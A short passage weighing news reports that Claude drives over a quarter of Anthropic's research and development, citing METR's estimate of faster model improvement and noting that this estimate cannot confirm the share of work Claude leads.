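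Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. Separately from this plan, the nonprofit METR has already studied internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the acceleration. This supports the view that Claude contributes substantially to the research, but an estimate of how fast the models are improving can't confirm that Claude leads 26% of the work.
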